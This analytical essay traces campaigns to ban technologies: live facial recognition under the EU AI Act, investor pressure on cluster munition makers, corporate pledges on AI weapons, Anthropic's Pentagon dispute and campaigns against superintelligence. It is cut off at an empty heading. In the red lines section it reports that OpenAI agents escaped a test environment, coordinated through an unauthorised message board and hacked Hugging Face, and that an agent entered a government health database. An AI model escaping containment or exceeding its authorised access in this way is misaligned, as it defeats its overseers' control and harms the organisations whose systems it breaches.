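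Police in Frankfurt have used live facial recognition around the main station since July 2025. That October, it helped them find a missing 16-year-old girl who was in an acute psychological crisis, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Helps Rescue Missing Teen in Frankfurt* (2025). Officers might have found her without it, but a parent would want them to use whatever was quickest.

The same cameras also show why campaigners object. One points at the door of Doña Carmen, a support centre for sex workers, where women come for legal and medical advice and expect anonymity. Together with the GFF, a German civil liberties group that brings test cases, the centre sued the police in December 2025. GFF's *Large-scale AI-supported video surveillance in Frankfurt city center* explains that the software has to analyse the face of everyone who passes to recognise one person. Restricting the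 list of wanted people therefore does not reduce the number of people the police scan.

The two sides disagree mainly about when the harm occurs. If it occurs when police identify someone, a narrow search harms few people, and the safeguards in Article 5 are reasonable. But every camera does harm, even one that looks for a single missing child, if people change their behaviour because they might be scanned. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has repeatedly treated this intimidating effect of surveillance as a threat to basic rights. The GFF hopes to take the case to that court and to the EU's Court of Justice, which could rule on what Article 5 means.

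### Two years of the ban

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. That spring, Hungary's parliament gave police the power to ban Pride marches and to use facial recognition against anyone suspected of a petty offence, including people who attended a banned march. Attendees risked fines of up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors the use of algorithms, pointed out that the Act's ban has no exception for minor offences. The Commission replied that legality depended on whether the police identified people live or afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. The coalition had tried to close this gap for recorded footage.

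In September 2025 three civil liberties groups asked the Commission to begin legal proceedings against Hungary (ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025)). In 2026 the Court of Justice ruled against Hungary's restrictions on LGBTI content, which were the basis for the Pride ban, but that case dated from 2022 and did not test Article 5.

Italy is a clearer example of how the Act can restrain a government. In 2021 it became the first EU country to adopt a moratorium on facial recognition in public places. In 2026 Giorgia Meloni's government drafted a decree to bring Italian law into line with the AI Act and allow live searches. The draft also let police collect biometric data from everyone passing through squares, stadiums and public events, and keep it for seven days in case a crime occurred. On 14 July the data protection authority objected that this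 collection was indiscriminate. At the end of the month a Commission spokesperson publicly pointed out that the Act forbids live identification outside strictly limited exceptions. Benifei, whom the coalition had lobbied in 2022, announced that he would question the Commission about the decree (Magenta, 2026, *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*).

The government changed the decree before approving it on 4 August. Cameras could still record everyone, but police could run facial recognition on the footage only after confirming that an offence had taken place (noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026)). A public prosecutor authorises live searches for preventive purposes, although some members of the governing majority wanted a judge to do it. The decree tells police to delete data they collect without permission, except data they lawfully obtained on "another legal basis". Il Sole 24 Ore's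 *Facial recognition* found that the government had not defined this phrase. Italy had switched on live facial recognition by 1 October (McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026)).

Germany has changed its position too. In November 2021 the parties forming a new government promised to rule out biometric recognition in public places. In July 2026, under a different government, the Bundestag approved a bill that would let the Federal Police use live recognition in emergencies. Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* noted doubts about whether enough members had been present, and the bill still needed the upper house's approval. The state of Hesse already has its own law, and Lower Saxony, Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein have introduced bills.

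Formal enforcement has been slow. According to La Provincia Unica Tv's *Ue* (2026), the Commission said in July 2026 that the ban had applied since 2025 and would become enforceable during 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum found that data protection authorities had previously penalized only private companies over biometric identification in public places. But regulators have stopped police projects by objecting to them. IrpiMedia (2026) reported that Italy's interior ministry suspended a facial recognition system at Rome's Olympic stadium in 2025 after the data protection authority challenged it.

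The EU has not weakened the ban. The July 2026 amendments, meant to simplify the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They removed no prohibitions and added two, bringing the list in Article 5 from eight to ten (*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). Jakubowska argued in 2024 that the Act set a valuable precedent by accepting that governments must ban some uses of AI outright, and the longer list suggests she was right.

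### The worldwide letter

The coalition's allies also sought a ban outside Europe through the worldwide letter of June 2021, *Ban Biometric Surveillance*. Its signatories argued that no technical or legal safeguard could fully remove the threat from mass or discriminatory surveillance. Access Now, a digital rights group, drafted the letter with Amnesty, Human Rights Watch, EDRi, the Internet Freedom Foundation in India and the Brazilian consumer institute Idec.

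The letter's list of names is the best evidence of a link to disarmament. It includes Amnesty and Human Rights Watch, both members of Stop Killer Robots, as well as the Colombian Campaign to Ban Landmines, the Dutch anti-arms-trade group Stop Wapenhandel, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who has campaigned against autonomous weapons. The letter is therefore at least partly a product of the disarmament network. But these are only two of the six drafters and a few of the roughly 200 signatories, and most of the others work on digital rights, consumer protection or civil liberties.

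The connection to Reclaim Your Face is weaker. Its partners included Amnesty, Stop Wapenhandel and a German association of computer scientists for peace, but digital rights groups founded and led it. In their 2022 letter to MEPs, the campaigners cited American restrictions on facial recognition and Latin American court rulings, rather than weapons treaties, as precedents. They relied on a petition, complaints to regulators and meetings with legislators, all ordinary lobbying methods in Brussels. Like the American campaigners, they did not need a core group of governments or a forum shift. Reclaim Your Face therefore resembles the landmine campaign but is not a transplant of its model.

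Few results can be traced to the worldwide letter. Access Now does not claim that it led to any law, and the organisers last updated the list of signatories in December 2021. By May 2022 courts had ordered the suspension of facial recognition systems in São Paulo and Buenos Aires, but these rulings covered only particular local systems, and nothing shows that the letter influenced the judges. The campaigners complained that India, China and Russia were moving in the opposite direction. The letter was addressed to decision-makers everywhere, and no institution had the power to grant what it asked.

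## Pressure on companies

A company can stop making or selling a product as soon as its directors decide to, so campaigners often press companies, or the banks and funds that finance them, instead of governments. Campaigners against cluster munitions developed this tactic most fully, and they could cite a treaty. Those who later pressed companies over AI weapons and facial recognition usually had no law to cite.

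### Disinvestment from cluster munitions

The cluster munition convention forbids its members from helping anyone make the weapon. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation in the Cluster Munition Coalition, argued that lending to a manufacturer or buying its shares counts as help, even if the manufacturer is in a country outside the convention. In October 2009 PAX and a Belgian group published a report that named manufacturers and their investors. PAX updated it almost every year as part of a campaign called Stop Explosive Investments.

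The 2018 edition of *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions* (Beenes and Uiterwaal) explains how the lists worked. Researchers looked for companies that had made cluster munitions or their key components since 30 May 2008, the day governments adopted the convention. They accepted a published contract or a line in a government budget as evidence. Then they searched for banks, insurers and pension funds with money in those companies. They put the companies on a "Red Flag List" and the investors in a "Hall of Shame". Institutions that refused all business with manufacturers went into a "Hall of Fame", and those with incomplete policies were listed as "Runners-Up".

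A company counted as a manufacturer even if cluster munitions brought in only 1 per cent of its sales. Campaigners wanted investors to avoid the whole company, because refusing to finance only the weapon would achieve little if the firm could spend a general loan on it. Keeping a cluster munitions business could therefore cost a conglomerate far more than the business earned.

In 2009 the researchers found 30 financial institutions with policies against investing in cluster munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Ban Investment in Cluster Munitions* (2009). By 2018 they found 110, including large banks such as HSBC. All but one of the 48 institutions in the Hall of Fame came from countries that had joined the convention, which suggests the treaty gave investors a reason to act.

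The total invested is a less reliable measure. It fell from $31 billion in the 2017 edition to $8.7 billion a year later, but mainly because two American companies, Textron and Orbital ATK, had stopped making cluster bombs and so dropped off the list. An earlier edition had listed nearly $25 billion invested in those two, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*. That is more than the fall, so there is no sign that investors were leaving the other manufacturers in large numbers.

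Some governments turned the campaign's demand into law. Belgium did so first, in March 2007, before the convention existed. Anyone who breaks its law risks up to five years in prison, but PAX's *Countries' best practices* (2018) points out that the law exempts funds that track a share index. The law also relies on an official list of manufacturers, which the responsible minister had not published more than ten years later. Ireland's law covers only public money and provides for no monitoring. Italy made financial assistance to production a crime in 2011, with a minimum sentence of three years, and its parliament passed a more detailed law on investors in 2021. Eleven countries had laws of this kind by 2018, and officials of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) counted twelve in April 2026.

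Several manufacturers stopped making cluster munitions, though not always because of investors. Singapore Technologies Engineering stopped in 2015. Its president told PAX that the decision came partly because investors often asked where the company stood, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025).

Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in August 2016 that it would stop making them. A financial analyst quoted in Conn's *Success for Cluster Munitions Divestment* (2016) wrote that the weapon had kept many European funds from buying Textron's shares. But Abramson and Jensen's *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (2016) reports that the company gave the US securities regulator other reasons, "reduced orders" and the difficulty of getting official approval for sales. The American government had budgeted no money for new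 purchases since 2007, and in May 2016 it suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia, which had used Textron's weapon in Yemen. Investors may have hastened the decision, but the loss of customers was probably the larger cause. Orbital ATK's exit is not separate evidence of investor pressure, because the company made a component used only in Textron's weapon.

Northrop Grumman's case is better evidence of stigma. When it bought Orbital ATK, the company inherited a contract to test the US government's ageing stocks of cluster munitions. It gave up that work in January 2021, although the customer was still paying (Human Rights Watch, *US Defense Contractor Distances Itself from Cluster Munitions*, 2021).

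Investors seem to have had the most influence on Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate that sells far more than weapons. Norway's state fund had excluded it since 2007. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Dong-kwan Accelerates ESG Management* reported that another company in the group tried to do business with Dutch financial firms in 2018 and gave up, and that the cluster munition business was hurting overseas sales. At the end of 2020 Hanwha sold that business, mostly to a company set up by the employees who were moving with it. A few months later the fund's ethics advisers recommended lifting the exclusion (Council on Ethics, *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Hanwha Corp*, 2021).

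The pressure therefore worked on Hanwha as campaigners intended, but it did not end production in South Korea. The defence ministry confirmed that an unnamed contractor had made cluster munitions in 2024.

Israel's experience shows a similar limit. Elbit Systems bought the country's last known manufacturer in 2018 and later confirmed that it had stopped making the M999, an artillery shell that scatters bomblets. The US Army liked the design and renamed it the XM1208. In 2025 the Pentagon ordered at least $210 million worth of these shells from a manufacturer that the Israeli government owns, according to the reports cited in Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026). That manufacturer has no private shareholders whom campaigners could ask to sell. PAX's lists mostly left out state-owned manufacturers because researchers could find no investors to name.

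### Pledges on AI weapons

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the AI researchers' letter of 2015, published Conn's article on Textron. Conn called the decision further evidence that disinvestment changes what companies do, and hoped the method would work on nuclear weapons too. Campaigners against AI weapons, however, mostly asked companies for promises.

In August 2014, Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles, became the first robotics company to pledge not to build killer robots. Its open letter also endorsed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' call for a ban, which shows the campaign's influence. The company said it was putting ethics ahead of future revenue. But it continued to work for military customers, and it had no autonomous weapon to give up.

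Google had a contract to supply software to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review. Employees feared that the military would use the same software to choose targets for strikes, although Maven was not an autonomous weapon.

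The protest began inside Google, and the killer robots campaign joined in. Members of ICRAC, the group of academics that had helped found the campaign, organised a letter of support that more than a thousand researchers signed. In June Google responded by announcing that it would let its Maven contract lapse the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work such as cybersecurity. The Pentagon continued Maven and got the software from other contractors, including Palantir.

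Google's employees had this influence because experienced AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. That influence had faded by April 2024, when the company dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published an industry-wide pledge. Signatories promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and asked governments to pass laws against them. About 160 companies and organisations and some 2,400 individuals signed at the launch, including Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and its head, Demis Hassabis. Most of the signatories were robotics firms, research groups and academics who did not make weapons, so the promise required little of them. The institute also had no equivalent of PAX's researchers, who checked each company's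 record and published the results every year.

In February 2025 Google removed the list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance, from its AI principles. In a blog post, Hassabis and a colleague, James Manyika, cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI to support national security, among other aims. The new principles still promised human oversight and respect for international law.

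Google's change has a serious argument behind it, since a democratic army may be worse off if its country's best engineers refuse to help it. But the way Google made the change shows how little a company's promise restrains it. Lithuania had to wait six months to leave the cluster munition convention, whereas Google only had to edit a web page, and no court or regulator had any obvious power to stop it. The safety frameworks that AI companies have published for their most capable models have the same weakness unless a law requires them.

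### Facial recognition after 2020

American technology companies made a different set of promises in June 2020, within three weeks of George Floyd's murder, in response to national protests. Amazon was among them, though it had resisted more direct pressure before. In 2018 some of its employees asked it to stop selling its Rekognition software to police. In May 2019 a shareholder proposal to stop selling the software to government agencies received under 3 per cent of the vote.

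| Company | Decision in June 2020 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software | In 2023 it won a British government contract, reportedly worth £54.7 million, for a biometric system that includes face matching |
| Amazon | Barred police from using Rekognition's face matching for one year | In 2021 it extended the pause without an end date |
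| Microsoft | Promised not to sell facial recognition to American police until Congress regulated it | Congress passed no such law, and in 2024 the company added a similar ban to the terms of its cloud service for OpenAI's models |

All three companies kept at least the letter of their promises, though the wording still allowed them to do a lot. IBM said that the British system was not a general-purpose product and that the company still opposed mass surveillance. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project using Rekognition to search images and videos for things such as weapons and nudity. Amazon replied that nothing in the disclosure violated its pause, which covered only comparing faces.

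Microsoft's promise is the firmest because it is part of customers' contracts, so a police department that ignored it would be in breach. But only Microsoft can enforce those terms, and it can change them.

The promises had a limited effect on policing because these companies were not the main suppliers. Specialists such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia kept selling to police, and several of the wrongful arrests on the ACLU's list came after June 2020. A city ban applies to the police department whichever company makes the software. Amazon and Microsoft recognised this and asked Congress for rules. That was partly in their own interest, because a law would also have bound the competitors taking the business they had given up. A weak federal law could also have overridden the stricter local bans.

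### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In later negotiations over how the military could use Claude, the company wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

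Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was narrower than the killer robots campaign's. The company stated that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to run them and offered to work with the department on making it more reliable. Unlike the campaigners' argument from human dignity, this argument weakens as the technology improves. Anthropic did object on principle to mass surveillance of citizens, which it called undemocratic.

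The Pentagon's demand also has a reasonable basis. Elected governments and courts decide what an army may do, and few people would want a private supplier to overrule them in the middle of an operation. Anthropic accepted this, saying in a later statement that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its two exceptions concerned broad categories of use.

The phrase "all lawful purposes" made the law the only limit, and American law does not forbid fully autonomous weapons. If Congress had banned them, the department's wording would have excluded them, and the ban would have applied to every other AI company too. A manufacturer in a country that has joined the cluster munition convention does not face Anthropic's choice, because its government has given up the right to buy cluster munitions.

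The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to drop the two conditions (ASIS International, *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the evening before, saying he could not agree "in good conscience". President Trump then announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government usually applies that label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and bars defense contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, so it threatened much more of Anthropic's business than the original contract.

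The department had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation under one law was "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). About a week later Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the department still considered Anthropic a risk (Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

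On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had enough reason to consider it a security risk to keep Claude in its systems. The ruling weakens the position of any AI company that wants to set limits on military customers. No law required Anthropic's two conditions, and after the company refused to drop them, the government imposed a penalty that also affects its business with defence contractors.

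Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review, Press Rundown reported. Its victory in California did not lift the designation that the Washington court had upheld.

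## Campaigns for limits on frontier AI

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how a customer could use an existing model. Other groups campaign for governments to decide which models companies may build. Some target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and others target superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built superintelligence, so a ban on it would be preventive, as the ban on blinding lasers was.

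### From a pause to a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the researchers' letter against autonomous weapons, published another open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories were to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts could audit. The letter said that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No laboratory stopped. Musk announced his own AI company four months later.

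In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement with a stronger demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) lists signatories including Susan Rice, a Democratic former national security adviser; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; and Mike Mullen, a former head of the US armed forces.

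Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the protest group PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for a treaty halting the training of the most powerful models until developers know how to make them safe. Stop AI, a smaller American group, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. PauseAI does not let its members break the law, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. In 2025 a handful of activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One, Michael Trazzi, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week because he thought a company could easily ignore a one-day protest. The protests have stayed small. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

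ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies legislators, wants an international ban on superintelligence. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, proposes that a group of countries each forbid it at home and then use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to stop anyone outside the group from building it. He argues that inspectors could enforce this because the supply chain is narrow and data centres are visible to satellites. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. He also warns that better algorithms and chips may soon let developers build dangerous systems with equipment too small to monitor.

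Miotti answers doubts about whether rival powers would cooperate by noting that people also thought nuclear non-proliferation was hopeless, and that there has been no nuclear attack since 1945. The absence of attacks is weaker support than it seems, because the nuclear-armed states credit it to deterrence, which depends on having the weapons.

### The draft treaty

The most detailed proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The draft is an illustration by people who admit they are not well versed in international law.

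The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which engineers can estimate in advance. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to report the plan to a new International Superintelligence Agency, and could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal unless the agency granted an exception. Additional training of an existing model would be illegal above 10²³.

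These limits are very low. California's frontier AI law, which campaigners regard as modest, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft's ceiling. The draft would therefore stop the development of new frontier models, including many that nobody considers close to superintelligence. Its drafters accept this because they do not know how much more progress would produce superintelligence.

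The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a registered facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so anyone who stayed below the cluster limit could break the training limit only very slowly. The cluster limit turns a ban on a capability, which is hard to recognise, into a ban on equipment that inspectors can count. Rosert and Sauer thought that autonomous weapons lacked this advantage.

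The agency's executive council would have 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, and most decisions would need a simple majority. Removing the veto would make it harder for one country to block decisions, as Russia did in the CCW when it vetoed even the agenda, but it would also give the United States, Russia and China a reason to refuse to sign.

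The draft is much harsher on countries that do not join than the landmine treaty is. It bars them from owning or operating AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence, and provides for "Protective Actions" as a last resort. The case for a mine ban did not depend on Russia and China joining, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that a single superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, so a ban among only willing states would protect nobody. The draft's notes acknowledge that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Four failures in half a century is a good record for that treaty, but by the drafters' reasoning a single failure of a superintelligence ban could be fatal.

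### The red lines call

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) launched it with two other organisations on 22 September 2025, as heads of government gathered at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed at first. According to its website, more than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed, including former presidents of Ireland, Colombia and Peru, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several Chinese research institutes.

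One reason for this breadth is that the call does not commit anyone to a particular red line. The organisers give examples and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. Some are uses of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others are capabilities, such as systems copying or significantly improving themselves without human permission. The landmine campaign made a single demand that governments could accept or reject, but a government can welcome the idea of red lines and then oppose each one.

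The organisers also decided not to centre the text on extinction. They said most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed such a text. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which readers of early drafts had told them was more concrete for policymakers. In a discussion of the call, one reader regretted this choice, and another asked whether the organisers had also left superintelligence out of their examples to win signatures. The organisers replied that a red line on self-improvement would stop the systems that come before superintelligence.

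### The deadline

By 5 December 2026 governments had not agreed on any red lines. The organisers had hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would define them more clearly. They hoped that by the end of the year either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. Even under this plan, governments would have begun writing a treaty at about the time the call asked them to finish one.

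At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI, including loss of human control. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international discussion must not "drift toward global governance". The United States and China made a narrow agreement on AI incidents, which is probably the most concrete international result of the year.

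The call may have influenced some of the language. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for red lines and independent verification that month. But most of the new attention clearly came from incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In July a swarm of them had escaped from their test environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked another company, Hugging Face. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. Governments would probably have discussed these events without the call.

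On 23 November, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's document mainly called for investment in AI in poorer countries. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that governments should agree on "common baselines" for frontier AI and repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He had originally wanted that treaty by 2026.

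### What the campaigns took from disarmament

The Future of Life Institute has the clearest link to the weapons campaigns, because it had worked on autonomous weapons for eight years before it published the pause letter. Its letters of 2015, 2023 and 2025 are all short texts signed by famous researchers, though, a method that comes from the scientists' tradition rather than the landmine campaign.

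The red lines call has several weaker links to earlier weapons campaigns. It uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which Article 36 had already applied to weapons. The organisers list autonomous weapons among their examples, and the signatories include Russell, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. To argue that an agreement is possible, the organisers cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and other agreements, most of which were negotiated by governments that included the great powers. They do not cite the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and Stop Killer Robots are not among the organisations that the website lists, so none of the gatekeepers that made landmines an international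 issue has signed the call.

The phrase "red lines" has a different history. In January 2021 EDRi, then campaigning against facial recognition, and about sixty other groups asked the European Commission to put red lines into its planned AI law. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on that law, later signed the worldwide call, but EDRi is not listed as a signatory. Diplomats and journalists have used the phrase for decades, so the shared wording is weak evidence that campaigners on frontier AI borrowed from those on facial recognition.

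The protest groups cite other precedents. Felix de Simone, an organiser for PauseAI in the United States, used to work on environmental policy and draws on the climate movement. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, cites the campaign to abolish the slave trade, and Trazzi cites Gandhi. Miotti and the drafters of the treaty look to nuclear arms control, which depends on the most powerful states accepting limits together and checking each other's compliance.

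| Campaign | Evidence of a link | Inheritance from disarmament |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's letters | Same organisation and method as its work on autonomous weapons | Real, but from scientists' campaigns |
| Red lines call | Some signatories, the phrase "meaningful human control", autonomous weapons as an example | Partial |
| ControlAI | Cites nuclear non-proliferation; endorsed by the Future of Life Institute's director | Mostly resemblance |
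| Draft treaty | Cites arms control treaties | From arms control, not from the landmine campaign |
| PauseAI and Stop AI | Activists cite climate protest, abolition and Gandhi | None shown |

None of these counts as a transplanted campaign by the standard used for the earlier cases, because none has a core group of governments or an organised coalition comparable to the ICBL. The campaigners could have borrowed more from the landmine ban, since veterans of that campaign are still active and several work on AI in weapons.

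### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI has counted its results more carefully than the other campaigns. In December 2024 its staff began writing to British legislators they did not know to ask for meetings. At each meeting they explained the risk of extinction from AI and asked the legislator to sign a statement. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 legislators had signed. Of those who did not already support the campaign when they met its staff, about 48 per cent signed. Only about three employees worked on this full-time.

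These figures come from an evaluation by two members of the Torchbearer Community, one of whom posts as lgonza. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest. The yearly rates below follow from the total and duration they give for each campaign.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 members of the British and devolved parliaments | 16 months | 94 |
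| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs who signed a motion | 3.5 years | 118 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | About 1 year | 87 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate policies | About 50 | 3 years | 17 |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 |
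| Results UK, an anti-poverty charity | More than 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 9 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | Not comparable |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 1 year | Not comparable |

The ranking depends on whom the evaluators count. ControlAI's 125 include 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and the 93 at Westminster are split almost equally between the Commons and the unelected Lords. That leaves roughly 46 MPs, or about 35 a year. Zero Hour signed up 192 MPs in five and a half years, about the same rate, and the People's Pledge recruited them more than twice as fast. ControlAI's record is still impressive for three people campaigning on an unfamiliar subject. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, and polls showed 61 per cent support for a referendum before the campaign started. MPs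 who supported the Big Ask did so by signing a parliamentary motion, which is easy for an MP to do.

The evaluators disclose a conflict of interest. Their community collaborates with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff, and ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The evaluators also chose the comparison campaigns, and a different eight might have produced a different ranking. Even a neutral evaluator could not tell from the same data how many legislators would have signed anyway as AI became front-page news, or whether signatures change laws. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act in 2008, and the evaluators acknowledge that the People's Pledge contributed to constitutional change, which is more than ControlAI had achieved.

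The statement the legislators signed was also milder than ControlAI's own goal. It mentions the risk of extinction and describes superintelligence as a threat to national security, but its only demand is "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so a legislator could sign it and still oppose a ban.

Some signatories have gone further. The campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties, tabled an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. The amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft, would let a minister order a data centre or an AI system to be shut down in an emergency that threatened lives, critical infrastructure or national security. The Commons had not considered it by May.

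On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, also drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence outright. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, it would create criminal offences, punishable by fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. It would cover systems able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities that protect national security. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing". This is the closest the campaigners have come to asking for a core group.

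The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament very rarely passes a backbencher's bill without the government's support, so the bill's main use is to attract attention. The subject got more attention that autumn. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate scheduled for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations must urgently agree that humans always retain control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

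ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, so it may have had some influence on this. But Burnham gave the committee a more immediate reason, a letter he had received the day before from the government's AI Security Institute. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the letter, which reported that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. AI companies also had far better access to ministers than ControlAI did. The evaluators found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

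### What legislators have passed

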